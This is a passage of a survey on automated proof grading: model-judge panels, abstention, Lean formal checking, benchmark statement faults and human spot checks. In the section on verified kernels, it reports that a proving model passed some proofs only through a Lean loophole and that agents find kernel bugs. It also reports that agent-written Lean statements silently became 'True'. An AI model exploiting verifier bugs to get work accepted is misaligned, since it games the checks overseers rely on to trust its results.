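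In the other case, ProofAutoGrader was too strict. A geometry proof used an approach not in the reference solution, and its main lemma omitted the condition that a certain line segment keeps a fixed direction. The lemma is false without that condition but easy to prove with it, and the rest of the proof was complete. Kong and colleagues call this kind of error recoverable. The human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader called the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it 0. Prompting the judge to attempt a repair before deciding whether an error is fatal could reduce such mistakes.

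Judging each step separately tends to make a grader stricter. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues accepted a proof only if the judge approved every step, which raised precision but greatly reduced recall. If a judge independently rejects each correct step with 3% probability, a valid 20-step proof has a 54% chance of passing.

A model's skill at writing proofs is also a poor predictor of how well it grades them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But these models often rejected valid proofs too, so proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with a score that combines rejecting invalid proofs and accepting valid ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs on these problems but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it graded.

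## Several judges, and graders that may decline to answer

A grader can also give the same proof to several judges and combine their votes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong proofs and 90% of right ones, and their errors are independent. All three accept a wrong proof with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. At least two accept it with probability $3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3$, or 2.8%.

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted |
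|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 72.9% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false positives but rejects more than a quarter of the correct proofs. Real panels do much worse at catching incorrect work, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

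Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 cases, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

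$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For this panel, that is $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, so the average of the nine votes varies as much as the average of about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority vote was right in 72.0% of cases and the best single judge in 71.8%. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same developer.

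People also disagreed on many of the test cases, so some of these errors are debatable. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot responses where each pair has a fixed right choice.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a later version of RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. A panel of 11 that mixed frontier models with small open ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent votes, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than that of the three frontier models (93.3%). Weak judges can raise this effective number of votes, which measures independence,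 while lowering accuracy. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

### Three cheap judges on 1,000 olympiad proofs

None of the judges in these tests graded full proofs. Grayzel (2026) tested panels that did in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues' set of 1,000 proofs with human marks from 0 to 7. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the candidate's proof, and gave a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof passed with a mark of 6 or more.

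Grayzel chose three cheap open models using one sample of 200 proofs, then compared them with two frontier models on another 200. The table shows how often each grader's pass-or-fail verdict matched the human verdict.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | \$0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | \$0.0035 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | 0.67 | \$0.0087 |
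| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | \$0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | \$0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | \$0.0036 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | \$0 |

GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and its rate of agreement with people was between 2 points lower and 6 points higher (90% interval). The sample is too small to rank the leading graders. The majority vote did not beat the best single judge.

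Grayzel then ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which had passed with the human graders. The reported rates are enough to work out how many judges accepted each proof:

| Judges that accepted | Proofs people passed | Proofs people failed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 265 | 45 |
| Two | 46 | 62 |
| One | 18 | 107 |
| None | 12 | 445 |

Requiring unanimity means accepting only the first row, which gives a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.777. A majority vote also accepts the second row, which raises recall to 0.912 but lowers precision to 0.744. The two rules agree with people at similar rates overall, 87.9% for unanimity and 86.3% for the majority. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone reached 87.3%, so the panel's main advantage is the choice between precision and recall.

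The same counts show that the judges' errors were not independent. Of the 659 proofs that human graders had failed, the three judges individually accepted 63, 120 and 183. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 3 of the same proofs. They accepted 45, about 14 times as many. Dropping Gemma from the unanimity rule would have changed the verdict on only one proof.

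Not all of the 45 are clear mistakes by the judges. Human graders had given 32 of them a 4 or 5, but the judges' scale lacks those marks, so a judge had to choose between 1 and 6. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks, and its grades agreed with the cheap judges' on 10. Even so, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the judges passed unanimously.

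The results also varied between runs. Over four runs on the 200-proof sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, and the table above shows its best run. Its average of 85.1% was still no worse than the frontier models' results by Grayzel's test, but Grayzel ran the frontier models only once. Unanimity among the three judges averaged 90.2% and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

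Precision and recall traded off again on Ma and colleagues' 435 proofs, although the best single judge changed. Requiring a unanimous vote gave a precision of 0.887, compared with 0.786 for a majority vote, but recall fell to 0.585. A unanimous panel can accept no more of the correct proofs than its strictest member does, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted only 61% of them.

### Judging without a reference solution

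Grayzel's judges could compare each proof with a correct one, which is impossible for a new theorem. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open and two frontier models without a reference solution or marking scheme. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models scored lower mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs, an error the paper calls a false negative. They were also less likely to give the same verdict when they graded a proof again.

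Grayzel suggests that the reference solution closed this gap by doing work the judge would otherwise have to do. That fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a reference solution made every judge more accurate. But the two studies also differ in their prompts, pass marks and reasoning settings. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting, which had raised its agreement from 72% to 84% on the first sample, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

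Naik and colleagues also improved the small models by making 12 calls to the same model with 8 different prompts. They ran one general prompt five times and seven others once each to check for particular faults, such as a theorem used without its conditions. The grader accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls did. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times or merging all the instructions into one prompt worked less well. Different prompts seem to make a model's errors less alike, so a panel does not always need different models.

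With the 12 calls, GPT-OSS-120B reached a balanced accuracy of about 86% on IMO-GradingBench. Grayzel's figures imply about 85% for the same model with one call and a reference solution. This comparison is rough, partly because Naik and colleagues tuned their prompts on some of the benchmark's proofs.

### Repeating the same check

When a grader runs one judge several times, the choice between majority and unanimity matters even more. Suppose a judge overlooks a certain error in 70% of its runs. A majority vote over five runs accepts the flawed proof 84% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Requiring all five runs to accept lowers that to 17%, but it also rejects more correct proofs. If each run accepts a correct proof 97% of the time, only 86% of correct proofs pass all five.

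Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference on IMO-GradingBench. Their alternative checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from about 66% to 82% and lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

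The method may reject fewer correct proofs than it appears to. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks but the method, using GPT-5, had rejected. In 9, the judge had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, and in another 9 a minor one. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. A strict rule therefore needs a judge whose objections are usually sound.

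In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) also require every run of the grader to accept a proof. The grader first rewrites the proof as short modules with stated premises and conclusions, then checks each module separately. An extra run can only add objections, so more runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

Larger panels can set the threshold between these extremes, as the 8-of-12 rule does. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied 14 judges of feedback on school Python programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges veto an item worked better than a majority vote.

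### Declining as a choice between precision and coverage

A grader can also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is unclear. This usually makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but leaves some work ungraded. Evaluating such a grader requires both its precision and its coverage (the share of answers it grades), because it could reach 100% precision by accepting one obviously correct answer and declining the rest.

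*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader of this kind, which DeepSeek used to label proofs for training. A model judge analyses each proof several times and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1 each time. When an analysis reports a fault, further model calls check it, and a majority must confirm that it is real. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the grader discards the proof or sends it to an expert. The developers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no error rate.

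*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* measures the precision and coverage of a system that works without an answer key. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification. Model judges then check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines. Coverage is the share of all attempts that end in a certified answer, and precision is the share of certified answers that match the key. The table shows results for small open models, with three runs per problem. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

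| Test | First answers that were right | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500, first 100 problems | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| GPQA, 100 problems | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |

On AIME, precision was nearly twice the model's initial accuracy, but the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts. One of the 19 was wrong, and the 95% interval for precision runs from 78% to 100%. On MATH-500, there was little to gain because 290 of the first answers were already right and only 10 were wrong. The certified answers included about 256 right and 4 wrong ones, which is 6 fewer wrong answers but about 34 fewer right ones.

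### Is the checking better than voting?

With the same amount of computation, the model could instead answer each question several times and certify an answer only when the attempts agree. The study compared the two methods on GPQA, where a program can match the option letters exactly. The system wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem and a single answer took about 5,300, so eight answers used roughly as many tokens as the system. All eight agreed on 35 of the 100 problems, and 29 of those answers were right, a precision of 82.9%.

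The checking system reached 87.6% at the same coverage. The difference is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test does not show which method is better. The system also read far more text than the voting method, and matching the two on output alone does not account for this.

With 30 answers per question, voting reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage when the grader ignored blank answers, and 82.9% precision at 35% coverage when it counted them as disagreement.

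### Why the system declined

Most of these declines happened before any judge saw the solution. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 88 attempts ran to completion. In 52 of them, the rewriting model never produced a valid series of steps. A common fault was putting the label of a fact where the answer should be. In another 15, the rewriting model itself rejected the solution. The other 21 reached a judge.

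On AIME, 69 of the 90 attempts failed because the software did not finish, and only 2 ended in a recorded decline. The high precision there may come as much from the system failing on hard problems as from its judges catching errors. In a separate comparison on GPQA, replacing only the rewriting model raised coverage from 14.5% to 30.0%. A developer who treated every decline as a judge's rejection might have loosened the judging without fixing the rewriting. The reasons for declining therefore need to be counted separately, much as Xin separates parsing failures from rejections.

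Certification is also weaker evidence about the reasoning than about the answer. A separate model judge, working without the answer key, accepted 67.6% of the 105 certified GPQA arguments, although 87.6% of the answers were right. The judge saw a shortened version of each argument, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand, so the true share of sound arguments could be higher or lower.

The system performs better with stronger models. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) introduced it in *Theoria*, where it certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions with a precision of 91.4%. Judges that read each answer as a whole had similar precision at the same coverage, but they failed on largely different questions. Requiring both methods to accept an answer might therefore remove more errors than adding another judge of the same kind, though it would also reduce coverage.

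### Choosing a rule

Unanimity suits work where a false positive is serious, such as announcing that a model has proved a new theorem. A majority vote suits work where losing a correct proof is worse, such as a first pass over proofs that people will read later. In Grayzel's data, the two rules differ only on the 108 proofs that exactly two judges accepted. People had passed 46 of these and failed 62, so accepting the group is worthwhile if losing a correct proof is more than 62/46, or about 1.35, times as bad as accepting a wrong one.

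That threshold depends on the base rate. If only 5% of 1,000 proofs were right and the judges' error rates stayed the same, exactly two judges would accept about 7 right proofs and 89 wrong ones, and the threshold would rise to about 13. The judges would unanimously accept about 39 right proofs and 65 wrong ones, so even unanimous verdicts would need further checking on a test this hard.

A person should decide where the judges disagree, if someone has the time. In Grayzel's set, that means reading 233 proofs, 23% of the total. If the reader always reached the same verdict as the original human graders, the final grades would differ from theirs on 57 proofs, compared with 121 under unanimity and 137 under majority voting. Those 57 are all proofs where the judges agreed. A reader with less time should start with the 108 proofs that two judges accepted, since 43% of them were right, compared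 with 14% of those that only one judge accepted.

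## Checking proofs in a formal language

A panel of model judges can unanimously pass a wrong proof, because they all read ordinary mathematical prose and may miss the same gap. Lean avoids this by requiring the author to write the theorem and its proof in a programming language, so that a small program called the kernel can check that every step follows by fixed logical rules. Authors usually build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that have already passed this check.

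This short theorem is adapted from an example on the official website of Lean:

```lean
def fact : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n+1 => (n+1) * fact n

theorem fact_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < fact n := by
  induction n <;> grind [fact]
```

The first three lines define the factorial, which is 1 at 0 and grows by a factor of $n+1$ at each step. The next line states that it is always positive. The last line proves this by induction, with the automatic procedure `grind` filling in both cases. `grind` must produce a full proof, which the kernel checks, so a bug in `grind` might prevent a true theorem from being proved but could not by itself get a false one accepted.

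### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof and no kernel bug affects the result, the theorem follows from its definitions and the axioms it uses. This holds regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are the intended ones. If `fact` started at 5 instead of 1, its values would be 5, 5, 10, 30 and so on. These are all positive, so Lean would still accept the theorem, but the theorem would no longer be about factorials.

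An author can also leave gaps in a proof. The placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning, and the keyword `axiom` adds a claim without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any `sorry`. A grader should reject a proof if the list includes anything beyond the three standard axioms.

### A theorem about nothing

An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, contained a statement that was easy to prove for the wrong reason. The original problem is to prove that at least $n$ finite strings of a certain kind appear in an infinite repeating string of two letters whose shortest period is $N$, where $N>2^n$.

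The translation expressed "shortest" as the condition that no $N'<N$ is a period. But $N'$ can be 0 in Lean, and shifting a string by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every string. No string can meet the condition, so any claim about all such strings is true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows a model's proof that only derives a contradiction from $N'=0$. The proof is valid, so Lean accepts it, but it contains no combinatorics. Requiring $0<N'<N$ fixes the statement.

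### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks: CombiBench, miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath and ProverBench. The checks covered 13 released versions with 10,318 problems in total, many of them repeats. They produced 4,833 findings, of which the software could prove 398 mechanically.

Most of the others are warnings about Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, and so does $2-3$ when the numbers are natural numbers. The software looks for such operations and reports those it can't prove harmless. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

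The 398 are also very uneven, since half of them (199) are axioms in ProverBench that let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it. Neither total gives the share of problems that are faulty, partly because the same problem can appear in several versions.

The audit covers faults in the statements, in the checking and in the upkeep of the benchmarks:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and its cases of equality, but the Lean version has only the inequality | Too easy |
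| Missing condition | 997 points should have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but the Lean version lets all the points coincide | False statement |
| Impossible condition | A rule about the divisors of $n$ also covers $n=0$, where it becomes $0=1$ | Vacuous statement |
| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables in a formula | False statement |
| Software loophole | Before version 4.20.0, Lean could report success for a theorem that never reached the kernel | Unproved theorems pass |
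| Competing versions | Papers use different corrected copies of miniF2F without naming them | Scores are not comparable |

A problem from FormalMath shows how arithmetic conventions can make a true claim false. Let $M$ be the set of numbers $a^2+1$ and $N$ the set of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. For $b=1$ to 5, $b^2-4b+5$ is 2, 1, 2, 5 and 10, so $N$ contains all of $M$ and also 1. But in Lean's natural numbers, $b^2-4b$ is 0 for every $b$ up to 4, so the values become 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. Then 2 is in $M$ but not in $N$, so the claim that $M$ is a proper subset of $N$ is false.

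Judging a translation takes mathematical care, and the audit seems to get one wrong. It describes a ProofNet exercise on linear maps as broken because the Lean version omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The axiom of choice gives every subspace a complement, so the result holds without that condition, and the Lean version is just more general than the exercise.

Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and tested two proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original problems, but one solved 3 of the corrected ones and the other solved 2. On ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

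### Why people still have to read the statements

Automatic checks can find only faults that are visible in the Lean statement itself. *ProofPatch* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing such statements, reports that its strictest checks flagged 47 statements, only two of them wrongly. But the checks found at most 8% of the unfaithful statements. The unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but did not match the original problem.

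A language model can compare the two versions, but it raises many false alarms. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its flags were correct. This may be accurate enough for deciding which problems a person should read first.

The risk grows when AI writes the statements in bulk. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks. An audit found 1,091 propositions that had become `True`, which Lean accepts without real proof. The developers had to reconstruct these propositions before they could rely on later checks.

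### Formalising an answer before proving it

Lean can also grade final answers when there is no answer key. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each problem eight times and takes the most common answer. It then translates the problem and this answer into a Lean statement, checks the translation for consistency and tries to prove the statement. It accepts the answer only if Lean verifies the proof.

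They compared this with a model judge on their training problems. The last column can be calculated from the other two if both graders received the same answers.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted for every 1,000 right answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% | 161 |
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% | 305 |

The pipeline accepts about half as many wrong answers as the judge but misses more right ones, some of them because the translation or the search for a proof fails. Its precision is surprisingly low for a method that ends in a formal proof. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the stages before the proof. For example, if a question asks for the positive solution of $x^2=4$, the model answers −2, and the translation loses the word "positive", Lean will accept a proof that −2 is a solution.

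Rule-based checkers that have an answer key are much more precise, so this pipeline makes sense only where no key exists. Trying to prove the second most common answer as well would be a useful safeguard. If a question has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. In the example, trying to prove the answer 2 would expose the missing condition.

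### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than a person could read.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Running the code was only part of the work:

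| Question | What the checkers did | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Relied on Mathlib's own definition, which experts had reviewed | A false or vacuous statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof | Missing or altered files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | A proof of something else under the same name |
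| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels checked an exported copy that cannot run code | Kernel bugs and malicious code |

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis requires every complex zero $s$ of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, to have real part 1/2. It also excludes $s=1$. The zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns it a value, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the statement.

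*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. It also reports that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

The versions of two other kernels that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. A newer version of one of these kernels, con-leche, accepted the proof in just over three minutes. A grader that counted every missing verdict as a rejection would have marked this correct proof as wrong.

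Checking proofs with several kernels became more important in 2026. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and in August Lean's developers published reports on such bugs. The con-leche kernel comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. But Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and a compiler bug could still affect con-leche, so independent kernels remain useful.

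How often AI models exploit such bugs is less clear. Breitner had not seen an agent try to do so without instructions (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because of the loophole in older versions of Lean. This may have been accidental, but training that rewards accepted proofs would encourage it either way.

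On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed every check. Its theorems are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted them in a five-hour run.

The Lean proof settles whether the theorem is correct, but it does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide of 22 November reduces the result to thirteen simpler claims, which it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. A grader that also has to judge clarity or insight needs more than a formal proof check.

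### Pseudo-Formalization

In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues proposed Pseudo-Formalization, a compromise between model judges and Lean. It is the module-by-module check described in the previous section. The proof is rewritten in ordinary mathematical language but with the structure of a formal proof. It records which modules depend on which others, and these links may not form a loop, because that would make the argument circular.

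The model can then compare its version with the original and repair any differences. Next, it checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules used in it are correct. A final call determines which reported faults are serious enough to count.

In one olympiad solution, for example, an early result established that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of $S$ had the same sign, which is false for $\{1,-2\}$. The model caught the mistake once the premise and the argument appeared together in a short module.

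Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with a model judge that read the original text. Precision and recall here refer to finding errors, not accepting proofs.

| Test set | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 competition proofs with a label for every step | After eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms |
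| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed | Pseudo-Formalization found more errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 proofs of research problems with 24 errors identified by referees | In one run, recall was 66% against 54%, with precision of 77% against 76% |

The advantage on the last set is about three errors, so it is only weak evidence. Barkallah and colleagues' claim that their method is better in all settings is too strong, because when the task on Hard2Verify was to decide whether a whole proof contained an error, the method found more of the flawed proofs but was not always more precise.

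The method also cannot provide Lean's guarantee. The model may repair a gap or introduce a new one while rewriting the proof, and a language model still has to judge each module in a separate call. The method is most useful for research in areas where the formal libraries lack the necessary definitions.

### When formal checking pays

The main difficulty is writing the formal proof. Barkallah and colleagues noted that formalising research could take months or years of expert work, even with AI. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave mathematicians instructions for checking their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. The difficulty still depends on the field, because someone must first define any concepts the proof needs that are missing from Mathlib.

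One measure of the work of formalizing a proof is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which may explain why Lean contains few of the field's theorems. The factor also depends on how the author writes the formal proof. For example, the second Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more than 200 times shorter than the first.

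Formal checking is hard to justify for an integer answer with a reliable key, since comparing the answer with the key takes less work and is almost as safe. It is much more worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences and the proof is too long to referee. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By mid-November, the authors had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

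If a candidate submits a proof in prose and a model translates it into Lean, the model may fill a gap that should have lost the candidate marks. The accepted proof then shows that the theorem is true, but not that the candidate proved it. Similarly, a failed translation doesn't establish that the candidate was wrong. It is safest for the examiner to supply the formal statement and the candidate to write the Lean proof.

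The examiner's work on the statement is also spread over many submissions. If an expert spends an hour checking a statement and the grader then uses it for 1,000 proofs, the review averages less than four seconds per proof.

Sharing definitions through a library spreads this work over even more proofs, but any faults in the definitions affect those proofs too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

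## Human spot checks: how many, which answers, and how to correct the score

Few tests come with formal proofs, so most graders need people to check a sample of their verdicts. People also make mistakes, which limits what a spot check can establish.

### How often expert judges disagree

Dekoninck and colleagues measured this while building the Open Proof Corpus, a set of 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it.

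Each judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the name of the model. The judge marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. Guidelines set out which omissions a correct proof could contain. Four judges had first tried the procedure on about 300 proofs, and the researchers used the judges' disagreements to clarify the guidelines.

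Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, so the agreement figures leave out some of the hardest proofs to read. Judges could also mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of proofs.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

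$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904.$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% for each judge. But judges may overlook the same subtle gap, and such errors never show up as disagreements. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the same level of agreement would imply an error rate of 7.4%.

Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer guidelines would not have prevented them. Judges also did not mark most of these cases "uncertain", since they disagreed roughly three times as often as they used that label.

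With 5% of the labels wrong, even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them. The majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched 90.8%, about the same share as a second person would match.

Partway through the project, the researchers began showing judges a list of possible faults that OpenAI's o4-mini had identified in each proof. The list included no overall verdict. To test whether the list biased the judges, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

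This is only weak evidence that there was no bias. With 400 proofs from before the lists were introduced, the comparison could easily miss a shift of three points. The mix of problems also changed during the project. The judges said that the lists helped them find errors, which should have raised their agreement with o4-mini a little even without bias. Showing the list for a random half of the proofs would have been a better test. The researchers did leave the lists out of their experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs.

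### Why the best system got "six or seven" out of ten

Grading research mathematics is harder still. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Thirty expert referees met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each. Random animal names hid which system had written each solution.

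The referees chose between "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the editors then settled on one verdict. "Essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as a pass. If a proof had a mathematical error, the choice between minor and major revisions depended on whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix the error without checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were.

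The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave its score as "six or seven" and attributed the range to answers close to the pass mark. The official report points instead to repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, which left ProofCouncil with six passes and no answer to Problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have received the top verdict on that problem otherwise, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, did.

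| Treatment of Problem 6 | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Solved by any system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Count the missing solution as a failure | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Assume ProofCouncil would have passed | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Howlett also gave ranges for ChatGPT ("four to five") and for the problems that at least one system solved ("six to seven"), and Problem 6 would account for both. The referees debated whether one of ProofCouncil's solutions deserved "major revisions" or "reject", but it failed either way. The uncertainty therefore came from a missing answer rather than a disagreement about mathematics.

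Other accounts chose differently. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported six out of ten. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) also counted six and left Problem 6 out of its analysis. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that the system had solved nine problems in the next round, two more than before, which implies seven in June. By the referees' verdicts, the increase was three. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring had changed.

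With only ten problems, whether the score is six or seven matters little. Even with perfect grading, six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88% on problems like these.

The referees often disagreed about the details. When Barkallah and colleagues built their test set from these solutions, they dropped one system and then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which were 16 of the remaining 29 or 30. They probably required agreement on more than pass or fail, because only 3 of the 16 counted as correct. Experts also differ when they give marks. In Ospanov and colleagues' test with planted errors, the weighted kappa between two experts was 0.76.

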